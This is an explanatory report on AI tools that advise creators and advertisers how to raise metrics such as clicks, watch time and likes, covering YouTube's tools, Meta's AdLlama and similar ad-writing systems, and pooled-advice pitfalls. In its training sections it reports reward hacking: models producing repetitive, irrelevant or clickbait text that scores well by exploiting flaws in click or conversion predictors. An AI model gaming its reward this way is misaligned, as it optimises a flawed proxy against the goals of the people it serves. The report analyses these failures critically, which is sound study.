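# AI systems that advise people on what to produce to raise a metric

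## What is metric-driven creative advice?

Metric-driven creative advice is guidance from software about what to make, or how to change a piece of work, in order to raise a number such as video views, headline clicks, petition signatures or sales from an advertisement. People have long given one another such advice. Editors ask for punchier headlines, and marketing handbooks list words that sell. More recently, software has become able to read the records of one person's audience and write a suggestion for that person's next piece of work in a few seconds. Such software is easiest to observe in video. YouTube (2026) reported in its chief executive's annual letter that more than a million channels a day used its AI creation tools in December 2025, though that figure covers all the tools, not just those that give advice.

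In this report, a creator is anyone who makes a piece of work, such as a writer, video maker, journalist, advertiser or petition author. An advisor is an AI system that suggests what a creator should make or how to change it. A metric is a measured number that people use to judge a piece of work. Click-through rate, for instance, is the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times a site showed it. Most metrics matter only as proxies for a goal that is harder to measure. A newspaper counts clicks because it has no easy way to count readers who understood the article. An advisor's objective is what its developer built or trained it to increase, which may differ from both the creator's goal and the metric the creator sees.

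The standard worry about proxies is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people aim at the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. A metric moves for several reasons, and progress toward the goal is only one of them. While nobody is trying to raise the metric, the other reasons may stay roughly constant, in which case the metric is a decent guide. Once people try to raise it, they use whatever raises it most easily, which may have little to do with the goal. How much worse the metric then tracks the goal varies, and sometimes it hardly changes.

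### From reports to proposals

The oldest tools only report what happened. An analytics dashboard shows how many people clicked, where they came from and at which second they stopped watching, but the creator has to work out why. If a video does well, the cause could be the title, the topic, the day of the week or luck, and the creator can't tell which from a single total.

Tests deal with part of that problem. In an A/B test, a site shows different versions of the same item to viewers at random over the same period, then compares the results. Suppose a thousand people see each of two titles, and 40 click on the first and 60 on the second, for click-through rates of 4% and 6%. Because viewers were assigned at random, the gap comes from either the titles or chance. News sites tested headlines this way for years before YouTube offered creators a tool for testing thumbnails, the small still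 images that advertise a video. Hanif (2025) announced the tool's extension to titles in *Transform your creative journey with the latest YouTube Studio updates*, with up to three versions per video, and reported that the thumbnail test had been used more than 15 million times. A year later, the count for titles and thumbnails together had passed 40 million, according to a YouTube statement quoted in *Next Year, YouTube Will Allow Testing Different Versions of the Same Video* (Heer, 2026).

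A test can only rank the versions someone has already thought of. If all three titles are poor, the test will only show which is the least poor.

YouTube's Inspiration tab began by reporting audience data and later also proposed what to make. Lindsey Gamble's *YouTube Updates the Inspiration Tab with AI-Powered Tools* reports that it used to be the Research tab, where a creator could type in a topic and see how interested viewers were and which related videos they had watched. YouTube kept that data and added video ideas and a button that generates an outline.

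*Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) describes a planned system that monitors how a thumbnail is performing and swaps in a better one without human involvement. *3 ways YouTube is helping news organizations build for the future* (Feldman, 2026) adds that these "dynamic thumbnails" can differ between audience segments. YouTube also plans to let creators test up to three cuts of a video to see which opening holds viewers best. Heer, relying on the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, reports that this feature will launch in 2027 and that an AI check will decide whether the cuts are similar enough to count as one video. Heer expects viewers to post confused comments about moments that occurred in only one version. The bigger change for creators is arguably that a metric would determine a video's first scene as well as its title.

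### What the tools on YouTube and TikTok do

YouTube launched the Inspiration tab worldwide in July 2025, according to YouTube's *Creator updates*. The tab, as YouTube's help page describes it, opens with nine video ideas based on the channel's data. Each idea comes with a summary and an image, along with indicators of audience interest, a digest of comments and "prediction signals" as evidence of how it might perform. The tab also explains how the idea fits the channel's earlier videos and lists related videos on topics that the channel's audience has watched in the previous 28 days. A creator who picks an idea gets a suggested outline, title, thumbnail and hook (an opening meant to keep people from leaving). The title suggestions draw on "similar videos and trends". Creators don't have to follow the numbers, and the help page tells them that low audience interest can be a chance to introduce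 a new topic.

In September 2025, YouTube announced Ask Studio, a chatbot inside YouTube Studio, the site and app where creators manage their channels (YouTube, 2025). The launch examples included requests for an update on how the last video is performing and a summary of what viewers think of the creator's editing style. The prompts in YouTube's *Ask Studio* starter guide are more directly about what to make, such as a request for three new video ideas based on the comments under an earlier one, or for a catchy title aimed at a new audience. YouTube also suggests asking where viewers' attention spiked and dipped during a given video.

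Ask Studio uses large language models, the kind of AI behind general chatbots. YouTube says it draws on the channel's own Studio data, public information from YouTube and YouTube's help material, and does not use private data from other channels. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, says the channel data includes comments, analytics and the performance of past work, and describes the resulting ideas as "tailored to what viewers already respond to". This data is a sensible source of ideas, but it is biased toward what the creator has already made, because it doesn't show how the same viewers would have reacted to something the creator never tried.

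Several changes in 2026 brought the advice nearer to the finished work:

- In September, YouTube extended a tool called Get Feedback, which reviews a Short (a short vertical video) before the creator publishes it, to users in the United States, as reported by Southern (2026), in *YouTube Gives You Feedback On Shorts Before Publishing*.
- At its annual event later that month the company presented feedback on unpublished drafts, with notes on pacing, structure and storytelling. Stout also describes title and thumbnail suggestions that match a channel's existing style.
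- In November, Ask Studio reached all users of the Studio app on Android and iOS, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube expands AI-powered creative chatbot to all mobile users*. Two weeks later creators could run several conversations at once, and Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube enables simultaneous queries in Ask Studio*, quotes a YouTube manager's picture of the result: thumbnail ideas in one chat, a quarterly performance report in a second, the mood of the comments in a third.

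Ask Studio's feedback on draft videos draws on "creative best practices" and historical retention data, which show the share of viewers still watching at each moment. A creator can therefore receive notes on an unpublished video that are based partly on when earlier viewers stopped watching. Ask Studio also reviews scripts, but YouTube mentions only the best practices as a basis for those reviews. News organizations are among the intended users. Feldman quotes a Dow Jones executive who expects the tools to help digital teams "optimize our coverage performance".

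TikTok's counterpart, Creator Search Insights, bases its suggestions on searches instead of a channel's history. Introduced in 2024, it shows creators topics that people often search for on the app and highlights "content gap" topics, which many people search for but few videos cover. The creator decides what to do with a suggested topic.

### Four things that can differ

Suppose Ines makes cooking videos because she wants people to cook. She considers a video successful if a viewer makes the dish that week. She can't see whether this happens, only the watch time, which is the number of minutes people spend on each video.

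Watch time is a plausible proxy for how useful a cooking video is. Someone who plans to cook the dish has a reason to watch every step, and someone who finds the recipe confusing will probably leave. Among the videos Ines made before she paid attention to watch time, the ones people watched longest may well be the ones they cooked from.

Then an advisor reads her retention data and finds that many viewers leave after forty seconds, just after the full list of ingredients appears. It suggests opening with the finished dish, adding a story and holding back the quantities until the end. Suppose this raises the average viewing time from four minutes to six, but the number of viewers who cook the dish falls from 80 to 50 per thousand. Some of the people who left at forty seconds had seen what they needed and gone to buy the ingredients, but the retention data doesn't distinguish them from people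 who were bored.

Ines's case contains four separate things, which are easy to run together because on a good day they all point the same way:

- Her own goal is that viewers cook. Nothing in the system measures it.
- The metric on her screen is watch time.
- The advisor's objective depends on its developer. It could be watch time. It could also be clicks, if the developer trained the advisor on click records, or approval from creators themselves, in which case the advisor would get better at writing suggestions that creators like.
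- The platform's commercial interest is revenue, which for YouTube comes largely from advertising and so depends on how much people watch across the whole site.

The objective is the hardest of these to identify for a tool like Ask Studio. YouTube's help page explains what data the chatbot uses but not what its advice is meant to raise, and there may be no single metric. A language model that was not trained on watch time will still tend to give advice about retention if it is given retention data. Creators can also rate each answer with a thumbs up or down, and YouTube uses this feedback to develop its products and machine-learning technology, so creators' approval may also influence the advice. Stout points out that YouTube runs a recommendation algorithm that outsiders cannot inspect and now also supplies tools for guessing how it will behave. It is not known whether those tools use any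 non-public information about the algorithm.

YouTube's commercial interest overlaps with the creator's, but less than the company suggests. TechRadar's *YouTube digs deeper into AI, changing your homepage* quotes an executive at the September 2026 event as saying "we only succeed when creators succeed". This is roughly true of revenue, since YouTube shares advertising income with creators in its partner program. But if Ines wins ten minutes that a viewer would otherwise have spent on another cooking channel, she gains and YouTube gains almost nothing. If her viewers close the app to cook, she has succeeded by her own standard, but YouTube has lost those viewers for the evening.

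Ines could ignore watch time, but if she also wants an income, that would make it harder to earn one. New channels need a minimum number of watch hours to join YouTube's partner program, and YouTube will double the requirement from February 2027, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube announces changes to creator monetization*. For a new channel, watch time is therefore a condition of getting paid through the program as well as a rough sign of whether the recipes work.

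Ines could also tell the advisor that she wants people to make the soup, since YouTube recommends starting an Ask Studio conversation with a clear objective. But the advisor would still have to answer from data that doesn't directly record whether anyone cooked it. The closest evidence is probably the comments, where a few viewers write that they made the soup and it came out too salty.

### Two routes to convergence

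If thousands of people who make cooking videos take this kind of advice, their work may become more alike. Researchers call this convergence or, often, homogenization. It can happen in two ways, which people frequently conflate when they argue about AI and creativity.

One way creators' work can become similar is through a shared metric. If many creators chase watch time, and the same few techniques raise it for most of them, they will end up using the same techniques. This can happen without AI, since creators with only a dashboard can copy whatever seems to be working for their competitors. An AI advisor may speed this up by finding the techniques sooner and recommending them to everyone.

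The second route is many people using the same assistant. If they ask the same language model for an outline, they may get similar outlines, because the model tends to reuse phrasing and structure across requests. This could happen without a metric, even to people writing stories for their own pleasure with no audience.

The two routes have different effects. When creators share a metric, the features that spread should be ones that raise it, or that creators believe raise it, and they should spread even among people who use different assistants or none. If the platform began to reward something else, the work should change too. When creators share an assistant, the common features can include turns of phrase that don't affect the metric, and some of these should disappear when people switch to a different model. The remedies also differ, because a wider choice of assistants would do little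 to counter the influence of a metric that everyone still has to raise.

Evidence for one route is therefore not evidence for the other. Most experiments on convergence compare people who write with an AI assistant and people who write without one, and the participants usually see no audience figures. These experiments can show that an assistant makes work more alike, but not what happens when everyone is after the same clicks. If videos on a platform grew more similar after an advice tool arrived, it would be hard to tell which route was responsible, since the tool would have brought a shared assistant and a sharper focus on the metric at the same time.

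Not all existing tools push creators toward similar work. Title suggestions based on similar videos and trends presumably make channels more alike, while suggestions that match a channel's own style should keep them distinct. TikTok's content gaps direct creators to subjects that few others have covered, although a gap will soon fill if many creators see it at the same time.

To separate the two routes properly, an experiment would need four groups: one with only the assistant, one with only the audience numbers, one with both and one with neither.

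## How is an advisor trained to raise a metric?

YouTube's help pages don't specify which metric, if any, Ask Studio's advice is built to raise. Meta has published more about AdLlama, a model that rewrites Facebook advertisers' text so that more people click on their ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula used to train AdLlama and the results of a large randomized trial. All the paper's authors work or used to work at Meta.

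AdLlama ran inside a Meta feature called Text Generation. An advertiser types the text of an ad, and the tool suggests new versions that the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. An ad can carry up to five versions of its text, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing ones more often.

When Meta released the feature in November 2023, the model behind it had learned by imitating examples of rewritten ads. Meta started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, one of its own language models. A larger Llama model had written the examples, following instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question". For an improved version, Meta added rewrites by human contractors. This training teaches a model to write like its examples, whether or not people click on that kind of text.

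### Turning old ads into comparisons

Meta already had click data from before the AI feature existed, when advertisers could write several versions of an ad's text by hand and let Meta test them. The image, title and targeting stayed the same, so only the wording differed. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of these versions and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, which left about 7 million pairs.

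Comparing versions of the same ad removes a lot of irrelevant variation, because a restaurant's ad and an estate agent's ad will get different click-through rates whatever their wording. The team also tried training a model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

The labels are still noisy. Suppose one text has a true click-through rate of 3% and another has 3.3%. Over 2,000 views each, they should get about 60 and 66 clicks, but chance moves each count by about eight either way, so the worse text will come out ahead more than a quarter of the time. The labels may also be somewhat biased, because Meta's testing feature shifts delivery toward the versions that are doing well, so the two texts in a pair may have reached somewhat different people.

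### A model that scores text

The next step is to train a reward model, which reads a piece of text and returns a single number, its score. The pairs don't contain scores, only winners and losers. Jiang and colleagues got from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. It assumes that the chance of text A beating text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

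P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Here x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the score of text A given that prompt. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and rises toward 1 as A's lead grows.

Suppose a bakery has tried two texts, and the reward model scores "Our sourdough sells out by ten" at 1.2 and "We bake fresh bread every day" at 0.8. The difference is 0.4, so the formula gives the sourdough text a 60% chance of winning. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. Here it is 0.51 if the sourdough text won and 0.91 if it lost. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty over millions of pairs as small as possible.

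AdLlama's reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen in training, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the shortfall must come from noisy labels, because no model can predict which texts won by chance. The reward model is still a weak guide to any single ad, but it can be useful because training averages over a very large number of texts, so random errors mostly cancel. If the reward model consistently overrates a certain phrase, however, that error doesn't cancel, and the next stage of training is likely to teach the advisor to use the phrase more.

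### Moving the writer toward high scores

In that stage, the language model writes a new version of an ad, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. This is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. Jiang and colleagues call their variant reinforcement learning with performance feedback, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. In Meta's variant, Facebook users show their preferences by clicking or not clicking, mostly without knowing that they are rating anything.

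The full objective is to maximize the average value of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x), π₀(·|x)) − α · length(y)

where y is the model's text, π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed reference model, normally the same model before this stage began. The average runs over prompts from a set of about 5.5 million human-written ad texts and over what the model writes in response. The weights β and α set how much the two penalties count.

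- The reward, r(x, y), pushes the model toward text that the reward model expects to get clicks.
- The drift penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero while the model in training writes exactly as the reference model would, and it grows as the model comes to favor text that the reference model would rarely produce.
- The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each token (a word or piece of a word). The team added it because the model tended to write ads that were too long. If α were 0.01, for example, a draft with 30 extra tokens would need a score at least 0.3 higher to be worth the length.

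The formula has no term for whether the ad is true, whether it sounds like the advertiser or whether the people who click go on to buy. The drift penalty discourages every kind of change from the reference model, so it helps to preserve these qualities only to the extent that the reference model already did well on them. Developers can use other rewards. Some base the reward on simulated audiences, and in principle it could measure a goal the creator has chosen.

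Jiang and colleagues found that training could reliably raise the score, but that after a certain number of steps the text became repetitive or irrelevant. This is usually called reward hacking, which means the model has found text that scores well because of flaws in the reward model. To decide when to stop training, the team tracked scores from another reward model, trained on different data, and had people compare a small number of outputs.

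A similar process can produce clickbait. Sudhir (2026), in *Improving GenAI Content by Teaching AI the Why*, warns that models trained only on engagement results often drift toward it. Slides for the same talk give the example of a model that came to write in a clickbait style after being trained on headline tests from Upworthy, a website that tested its headlines heavily. Sudhir's remedy is to have the model form and check hypotheses about why some content works, such as its emotional tone, and to train it on those hypotheses as well as the results.

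Sudhir calls this reward hacking too, but it can need a different remedy from the AdLlama problem. The reward model overrates repetitive text, but readers probably would not, so an independent check can catch the error. Clickbait may actually get clicks, in which case the reward model is right about the metric but the metric is a poor proxy, and more click data won't reveal that.

### The trial on Facebook

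From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the improved imitation model. They counted views and clicks on the direct-response ads each advertiser created in those ten weeks. Direct-response ads ask for an immediate action, such as a purchase or a sign-up. The advertisers produced about 640,000 variations of ad text.

Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The p-value was 0.03, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, since the paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 13%. Dividing each group's total clicks by its total views, with no statistical adjustment, gives a larger gap, 3.04% against 3.44%.

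Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8, while the number of ads they created did not change. According to the paper, this suggests that advertisers liked the suggestions better, which seems reasonable. But the extra variations make the result on clicks harder to interpret. Because Meta's delivery system favors the variations that do well, an advertiser who supplies more of them may get more clicks even if the average variation is no better. The trial doesn't separate the effect of having more variations from the effect of having better ones.

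More importantly, both groups of advertisers had an AI advisor, so the 6.7% measures what training on clicks added to an existing tool, not what the tool added to human writing. If the imitation model's suggestions were worse than what advertisers would have written themselves, AdLlama could have produced the same gain without improving on unaided writing.

The trial also measured clicks, though most advertisers presumably want sales. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that click-through rate is a proxy for the rate of purchases and say they used it because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. A text with 60 clicks might lead to one or two sales, far too few to tell it apart from a rival. The proxy is therefore weakest as a guide to sales when sales are too rare to check it ad by ad, which is also when it is most needed.

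The paper lists several other open issues. Ads that perform well may be less creative, and the model may not keep to the tone an advertiser requests. The variety of ads across the whole platform also affects how people experience it. The paper also suggests weighting the reward by how likely advertisers are to select a text. That would make the advisor's suggestions more usable, but would also train the advisor partly on what appeals to the people it advises.

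### Testing against human writing

A study on a large online shopping platform comes closer to measuring what AI adds to human work. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained a model to write product titles and compared its titles with those people had written for the same products.

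They first generated a million titles for 200,000 products. To keep the titles varied, they had a model imitate five different examples of good ad writing for each product. For two weeks, they showed these titles alongside the human-written ones to 5% of the platform's traffic. From the results, they formed about 500,000 pairs in which an AI title had beaten the human one.

The system uses direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score with a measure of how much more likely the language model is to write a given text than it was before training. Training raises the preferred text's score by making the model more likely to write it, and lowers the losing text's score by making the model less likely to write it.

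Noise was the main obstacle here as well. An early version, trained on 50,000 pairs, beat the human titles for only 42% of products. Chen and colleagues found that pairs from products with more views gave better results, and they introduced two weights. One gives more influence to pairs where the AI title won by a wide margin. The other relies on a duplicate of the whole test, run at the same time under identical conditions, and halves the influence of any pair that didn't come out the same way both times. They then tested several methods on a million new products, again against the human titles:

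| Method | Products where the AI title won | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model, no further training | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the most relevant good example | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Training on the winning titles only | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Direct preference optimization | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| The same, with both weights | 60.2% | +4.76% |

An ordinary language model with a simple prompt did clearly worse than people, and it needed training on click data to do better. These numbers can't be applied directly to Facebook, where the language, products and writers are different. But they show why AdLlama beating an imitation model is not evidence that it beats people.

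After the platform began using the trained system for all its traffic in late 2024, the gain over human titles was 1.11%, less than a quarter of the gain in the test, and revenue per thousand views rose by 1.02%. Chen and colleagues describe the human titles as informative but often stuffed with keywords, so they may not have been hard to beat.

### Adding other goals to the reward

Several later systems are designed to account for some of what AdLlama's objective leaves out. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes ads at the Chinese search company Baidu and is trained to increase conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wants, instead of clicks alone. Its reward combines measures of quality and diversity with a prediction of how often a view will lead to a click and then a conversion. In live use, its conversion rate per view was 9.19%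 higher than an older model's. A model trained only to imitate successful ads had already achieved a 5.25% gain, so more than half of the improvement did not require reinforcement learning.

In the paper's most informative experiment, the team added the parts of the reward one at a time. With a reward only for proper length and format, the model had a diversity score of 0.478 and a score of 0.881 for relevance, correctness and compliance with advertising rules. Adding the conversion reward more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, from 0.128% to 0.450%, but lowered diversity to 0.211 and the other score to 0.658. The full system, which also rewards diversity and correctness, raised both scores above 0.9 but lowered the predicted conversion rate to 0.203%. Some of the predicted conversions lost in that last step, more than half of the total, were probably never real, because a model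 can exploit a conversion predictor as easily as a click predictor.

This result bears on why work grows alike. The two versions started from the same language model and differed only in whether the reward included conversions, so the drop in diversity came from the metric. The diversity score measures the relevant kind of sameness because it penalizes phrases that recur across many ads. But the experiment covers only what one model writes, and people might not publish all of it.

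In *Beyond Quality*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) at Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social platform, likewise blame headlines that all sound the same on training for clicks or quality alone. Their system writes a set of headlines for each ad, and its reward averages five components, including predicted clicks, faithfulness to the ad's content and variety within the set. It raised click-through rates by 1.4% on the live platform. When they removed the click component, the share of headline styles that a set covered fell from 63% to 47%, whereas their explanation would suggest a rise. But the share fell whichever component they removed, so this is weak evidence either way.

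*INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a second Baidu system, addresses unsupported claims by training a model to write the descriptions under search ads over several drafts. After each draft, other language models check whether it contains useful knowledge and whether the advertiser's web page supports its claims, and they explain any failure. In one example, a draft for electric pianos offered free shipping, which the page did not mention, and the next draft dropped the offer.

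The reward is a weighted sum of the two checks, each worth 0 or 1, and the predicted click-through rate. The weights are 1, 2 and 5, apparently for knowledge, faithfulness and clicks in that order. Although clicks have the largest weight, they influence the reward less than faithfulness does, because raising the predicted click-through rate from 12% to 13% adds only 0.05 to the reward, while failing the faithfulness check lowers it by 2. The share of descriptions that passed the faithfulness check rose to 87%, from 73% for a system that wrote a single draft, with almost no change in predicted clicks. Baidu has used the system since late May 2026 for more than 140,000 advertisers. In the live test, it increased Baidu's advertising revenue by 0.74%, a figure that does not measure the advertisers' own sales.

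### Scoring without retraining the writer

Meta has also tried using scores to steer an ordinary language model without training it further. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) trained a small Bradley-Terry model on past randomized experiments. The language model writes five versions of a text, and the Bradley-Terry model ranks them. The language model is then given the ranking, describes what the better versions have in common and writes five more. After many such runs and a human review, the best candidates go into a live test, which gradually shows the better-performing versions to more of the audience.

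In the largest test, 5.1 million people received one of 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 by the AI system. The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human version, and the AI system wrote all of the top six. In two smaller tests, the leads were 46.7% and 36.2%. These figures somewhat overstate the AI system's advantage, because the best of 40 attempts will usually beat the best of 10 even if the two sources are equally good. More than half of the 50 versions also did worse than the average human one.

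The scoring model was poor at identifying the best email. The email it ranked first finished 43rd, and the one that did best was 19th in its ranking. None of its ten highest-ranked versions beat the best human email, but its top 30 included five of the six that did. Lee and colleagues conclude that people should use such a model to help decide what to test, but not to decide what to publish. An advisor that gives a creator only its top suggestion, with no test afterwards, goes against this advice.

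They also tested a second round of revision. The first round improved the texts according to both the scoring model that guided it and an independent one trained on separate data. After the second, the average gain over the first drafts rose slightly from 0.317 to 0.330 by the guiding model's scores but fell from 0.355 to 0.221 by the independent model's. This is a small-scale example of Goodhart's law. As with AdLlama, the results cover engagement, not sales.

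For the email test, Lee and colleagues trained the scoring model only on that advertiser's own past experiments. AdLlama's reward model learned from many advertisers. Pooling gives a model far more data, but what it learns may be wrong for a particular advertiser. Lee and colleagues leave comparing the two approaches to future work. Most individual creators don't have the choice, because they haven't run enough experiments to train a model of their own.

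## Does what works across creators work for one creator?

An advisor trained on many creators' results can be right about the average and still mislead the person using it. Suppose two food photographers post on Instagram. Ana has a large following and usually posts bright photos, while Ben has a small following and usually posts dark ones. Of Ana's last ten posts, eight are bright and get 5,000 likes each, and two are dark and get 5,500 each. Ben's two bright posts get 500 likes each, and his eight dark ones get 550. Both get 10% more likes on dark photos. But across all twenty posts, the bright ones average 4,100 likes and the dark ones 1,540, because most of the bright ones are Ana's and she has the larger following. A tool that learned from the combined figures would tell Ben to brighten his photos, which would probably get him fewer likes.

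Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives a well-known case from mental testing. People who work faster than others tend to be more accurate, but any one person tends to make more mistakes when they speed up.

For Ana and Ben, adjusting for the number of followers would fix the problem. But real creators also differ in ways nobody has recorded, such as how devoted their followers are.

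### Splitting the pooled estimate in two

In *DIRECT*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) looked for such reversals in 232,088 sponsored beauty posts that 1,527 creators published on Instagram in 2024 and 2025. They scored each image on 11 visual attributes using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a written description. For each attribute, they wrote descriptions of the two extremes and scored the image by how much better it matched one than the other. They then estimated how each attribute relates to likes, measuring likes on a logarithmic scale so that percentage changes count equally for large and small accounts.

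A pooled estimate uses all the posts at once and gives one number per attribute. It mixes two comparisons:

- The between-creator part compares creators' averages. Do creators whose posts usually show lighter skin get more likes than creators whose posts usually show darker skin?
- The within-creator part compares each post with the same creator's average. When a post shows lighter skin than is usual for that creator, does it get more likes than usual?

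In theory, the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the two:

pooled = w × between + (1 − w) × within

The weight w depends on how the attribute varies in the data. If creators differ widely but each sticks to one style, w is close to 1 and the pooled estimate is a poor guide to what happens when a creator changes style. Only the within-creator part is relevant to a creator deciding what to post next. Liu and colleagues call this part the creative effect. They call the between-creator part audience preference, although it can reflect anything that differs between creators.

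For skin tone, the pooled estimate is +0.95, where a positive number means that lighter skin goes with more likes. The between-creator estimate is +2.13 and the within-creator estimate is −0.64. Giving the between-creator estimate a weight of about 0.57 would produce the pooled one. These coefficients are in units of the CLIP score, not percentages. In percentage terms, the pooled estimate means about 5% more likes for each standard deviation toward lighter skin, while the within-creator estimate means about 1.8% more for each standard deviation toward darker skin.

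A tool built on the pooled figure would therefore recommend lighter skin tones, although creators' own audiences responded more to darker ones. Brands that followed this advice would hire fewer darker-skinned models because of a pattern unrelated to how an audience reacts to a given post. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to audience size, since creators whose posts usually show lighter skin tend to have more followers. Audience size probably doesn't fully explain it, because their model already adjusts for follower counts.

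The table gives the results for six of the attributes. A positive number favors the first style named.

| Attribute | Between creators | Within creators | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light or dark skin tone | +2.13 | −0.64 | +0.95 |
| Warm or cool colors | −3.90 | +0.18 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Female or male model | −0.84 | +0.99 | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Selfie or posed photo | +2.24 | −0.33 | −0.14 (not significant) |
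| Close-up or wide shot | −2.71 | −0.47 | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Text over the image or none | −9.04 | −2.68 | −5.39 |

The between-creator and within-creator parts have opposite signs for the first four of the 11 attributes. The pooled estimate has the wrong sign for two of the 11, skin tone and close-ups, but only the skin tone result is clear. The pooled estimate for close-ups is too near zero to distinguish from no effect, so a careful tool would give no advice based on it. It also lies outside the range between the two parts, which is impossible for an exact weighted average. This can happen because Liu and colleagues calculated the pooled figures separately, so the weighted-average formula holds only roughly.

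Pooled advice can also be right about the direction of an effect but wrong about its size. A one-standard-deviation increase in text over the image is associated with about 15% fewer likes in the pooled estimate but only about 7% fewer within creators. Part of that gap may come from errors in the CLIP scores, which shrink within-creator estimates more than pooled ones.

### What the pooled advice would cost

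To measure the difference, Liu and colleagues estimated the pooled and within-creator figures from 1,068 creators and tested both on 35,336 posts by 449 others. They scored each post by how far it departed from its creator's usual style in the recommended directions. For each standard deviation of this score, likes were 7.9% higher with the pooled figures and 11.5% higher with the within-creator ones, so the pooled gain was about 31% smaller. When the score used only the direction of each recommendation, not its size, the pooled gain was 18% smaller.

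The test used existing posts, and no creator received any advice. It shows which set of figures better identified the posts that did well, and that pooled advice was much better than nothing.

Each within-creator figure is also an average over many creators, so it may not hold for any one of them. The penalty for text over the image was almost twice as large for big accounts as for the smallest ones. De Sousa Lima and Goussevskaia (2026) studied more than 15 million sponsored posts in *Predicting Engagement with Sponsored Content Across Account Types on Instagram*. Their models used a post's wording, form and timing to predict its likes, and could explain 74% of the variation for accounts devoted to events, but only 33% for individual people and 21% for individuals with over a million followers. Some accounts had posts in both the training and test data, which may have inflated all these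 percentages. The results suggest that advice based on captions and timing has least to offer individuals with the largest followings, though they show how predictable likes are, not whether a given feature helps one kind of account and hurts another.

### Is the within-creator effect a cause?

Comparing a creator's posts with one another controls for everything about the creator that stays the same, but not for what changes from post to post. Reading −0.64 as the effect of skin tone therefore requires assuming that, after the study's adjustments, nothing else that affects likes tends to change along with skin tone. That would be false if, say, creators featured darker-skinned models mainly in campaigns for more popular products. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out such differences in products, campaign goals or sponsorship terms.

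The study adjusted for the other ten attributes. A simpler within-creator comparison without that adjustment gave the opposite advice on lighting and selfies. According to the study's calculations, a hidden factor would have to be about eight times as influential as the strongest measured factor to explain away the skin-tone result. This is only limited reassurance, because the measured factors include posting time, image shape and the number of faces, and the product being advertised could easily matter far more than those.

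The study uses double machine learning, which predicts both the attribute and the outcome from all the other recorded variables, then relates the parts of each that those variables don't predict. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested the same method on 663 Facebook advertising campaigns whose effects had already been measured in randomized experiments. In the experiments, the median campaign raised purchases and similar final outcomes by 5%. Double machine learning estimated the increase at 24%, even after adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user, so adjusting for many variables doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. The main source of error was that Facebook shows ads to people who are likely to respond. Comparing one creator's posts poses a different problem, so the size of that error doesn't carry over.

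The study also measures only likes and has no sales data. Likes depend partly on how many people Instagram showed the post to, and that number is not among the listed adjustments either. All the posts come from one category on one platform.

### Spotter's 49%

Companies that sell creative advice often make claims with much less evidence. Spotter (2024), a company that finances YouTube creators, launched an advisor called Spotter Studio in September 2024 for $49 a month. It analyzed a creator's whole channel and suggested video ideas, titles and thumbnails. Some of its advice was pooled across creators, including a list of words that "consistently overperform" in the creator's category. Spotter reported that, in early testing, videos made with the tool got an average of 49% more views in their first seven days than videos made without it. The trade press reported this difference as an effect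 of the tool, as in Tubefilter's *Spotter’s new AI-driven “brainstorm partner” is getting creators 49% more views* (2024).

A footnote to Spotter's *Ready to find your next hit?*, a sales page, describes the figure as the increase for videos "published after using Spotter Studio", from the company's combined data for January 1 to August 26, 2024. Spotter doesn't give the number of creators or videos, say which videos served as the baseline or mention any random assignment. At least three things could produce such a figure even if the tool did nothing:

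- Channels grow. If a channel's views per video rise by 5% a month, they will be about 48% higher after eight months.
- Creators choose when to use the tool. They may turn to it for their most ambitious videos, which would have done better anyway.
- A few hits can dominate an average. If nine creators see no change and a tenth gets 490% more views, the average increase is 49%.

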